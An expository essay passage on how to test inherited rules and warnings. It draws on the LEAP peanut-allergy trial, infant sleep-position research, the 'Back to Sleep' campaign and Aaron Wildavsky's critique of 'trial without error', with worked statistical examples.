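People who ignore a rule can provide evidence about it without anyone asking them to take a risk. Israeli parents provided such evidence when they fed peanuts to their babies. But people who break a rule may differ from those who keep it, as the healthy adopter effect shows. They may prepare a forbidden food differently, inherit some protection against its poison or live where it contains less.

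Such comparisons can also be too small to detect a rare harm. If 300 people follow a practice and none of them dies, the risk of death could still be as high as 1 per cent, by a standard statistical rule. A comparison of that size would reveal the danger of a mushroom that kills many of the people who eat it, but could easily miss that of a sleeping position that kills one or two babies in 1,000.

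Researchers can sometimes study people who break a rule for reasons unrelated to their beliefs about it. *Sleep position and sleep apnea in newborns* used observations of hospital babies, some of whom had to lie on their sides or fronts because of surgery or lung disease. The researchers chose this method because a randomized trial of sleeping positions would have raised safety concerns. But these babies were ill, so the results may not apply to healthy ones.

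A randomized trial avoids most of these problems because chance decides who follows the rule. LEAP's researchers could run one because the immediate risk was low. The babies were likely to develop an allergy later, but the skin test had ruled out those most likely to react badly at once. The researchers could also give some babies small doses first and stop if a baby reacted. This would not work with a death cap because its symptoms come too late.

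These precautions limit what the trial can show. Du Toit and colleagues can't say whether eating peanuts early is safe for the babies they excluded, and they did not study babies at low risk of allergy. None of the 319 babies assigned to eat peanuts died, but by the same statistical rule, that alone doesn't exclude a risk of death of almost 1 per cent.

Trials must be very large to detect rare deaths. *Obstructive sleep apnea is position dependent in young infants* estimates that researchers would need more than 7,600 babies to study the danger of front sleeping, and more than 76,000 for the smaller danger of side sleeping. They would also have to assign some babies to a position they suspected was deadly. Asking parents to stop using that position was a safer experiment. Before the mid-1950s, most books had recommended the back or side, so the "Back to Sleep" campaign returned babies to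 positions many earlier parents had used. The campaign lacked a randomly chosen comparison group, but the fall in deaths was large, rapid and repeated in several countries.

Two imperfect tests can be enough if they miss different dangers. Suppose a laboratory misses 20 per cent of the valley's lethal plants, and asking the neighbours what they eat also misses 20 per cent. Harmless plants always pass both tests. A forbidden plant that passes one test has about a 3 per cent chance of being lethal, so the newcomer should not eat it. If it passes both, and the tests fail independently, the chance falls to about 0.6 per cent, which is low enough for her to eat it. The second test adds nothing if it misses the same slow poisons as the first.

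### Wildavsky and "trial without error"

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that demanding proof of safety in advance can make people less safe. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he criticized a policy he called "trial without error", which allows nothing new until someone has shown it to be harmless. Often the only way to show this is to try the new thing, so the policy prevents people from learning what would make them safer. The policy also has victims whom nobody can identify, such as patients who would have lived if doctors had tried a new medicine sooner. Wildavsky preferred to let people run many small trials, notice their mistakes and correct them.

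The peanut advice is a good example of what worried him. Doctors tried to protect babies from peanuts before they knew whether eating them was harmful, and so kept many high-risk babies from the food that could have prevented their allergy.

Front sleeping is a harder case for Wildavsky. Parents tried a new practice on millions of babies, and many of the babies died, but for decades hardly anyone learned from the deaths. Trial and error makes people safer only if someone compares the results and traces the harm to its cause.

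Wildavsky's argument also requires that enough people survive their mistakes. Suppose that a group gains 10 from each trial that succeeds and loses 100 from each that fails, and that 1 per cent fail. The average gain is 8.9 per trial, so the group should keep trying new things. But if a failure destroys the whole group, it has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 trials. Wildavsky's argument fails in such cases because no later success can make up for the loss.

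A group can sometimes limit the harm from an error by trying something on a small scale first. If a village serves an unfamiliar mushroom at a feast, everyone may die, but if one person eats it and the others wait a week, at most one person will die, though the risk to that person is no smaller. A government can likewise try a new policy in one region before adopting it everywhere. The trial has to last long enough for the harm to appear, and someone has to be watching for it.

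People who defend a warning can misuse this reply by claiming that any mistake would be catastrophic. They should also have to consider what could happen if everyone keeps obeying the warning. Doctors feared that babies who slept on their backs might choke to death, but babies were already dying while sleeping on their fronts, and refusing to test the warning exposed them to that danger.
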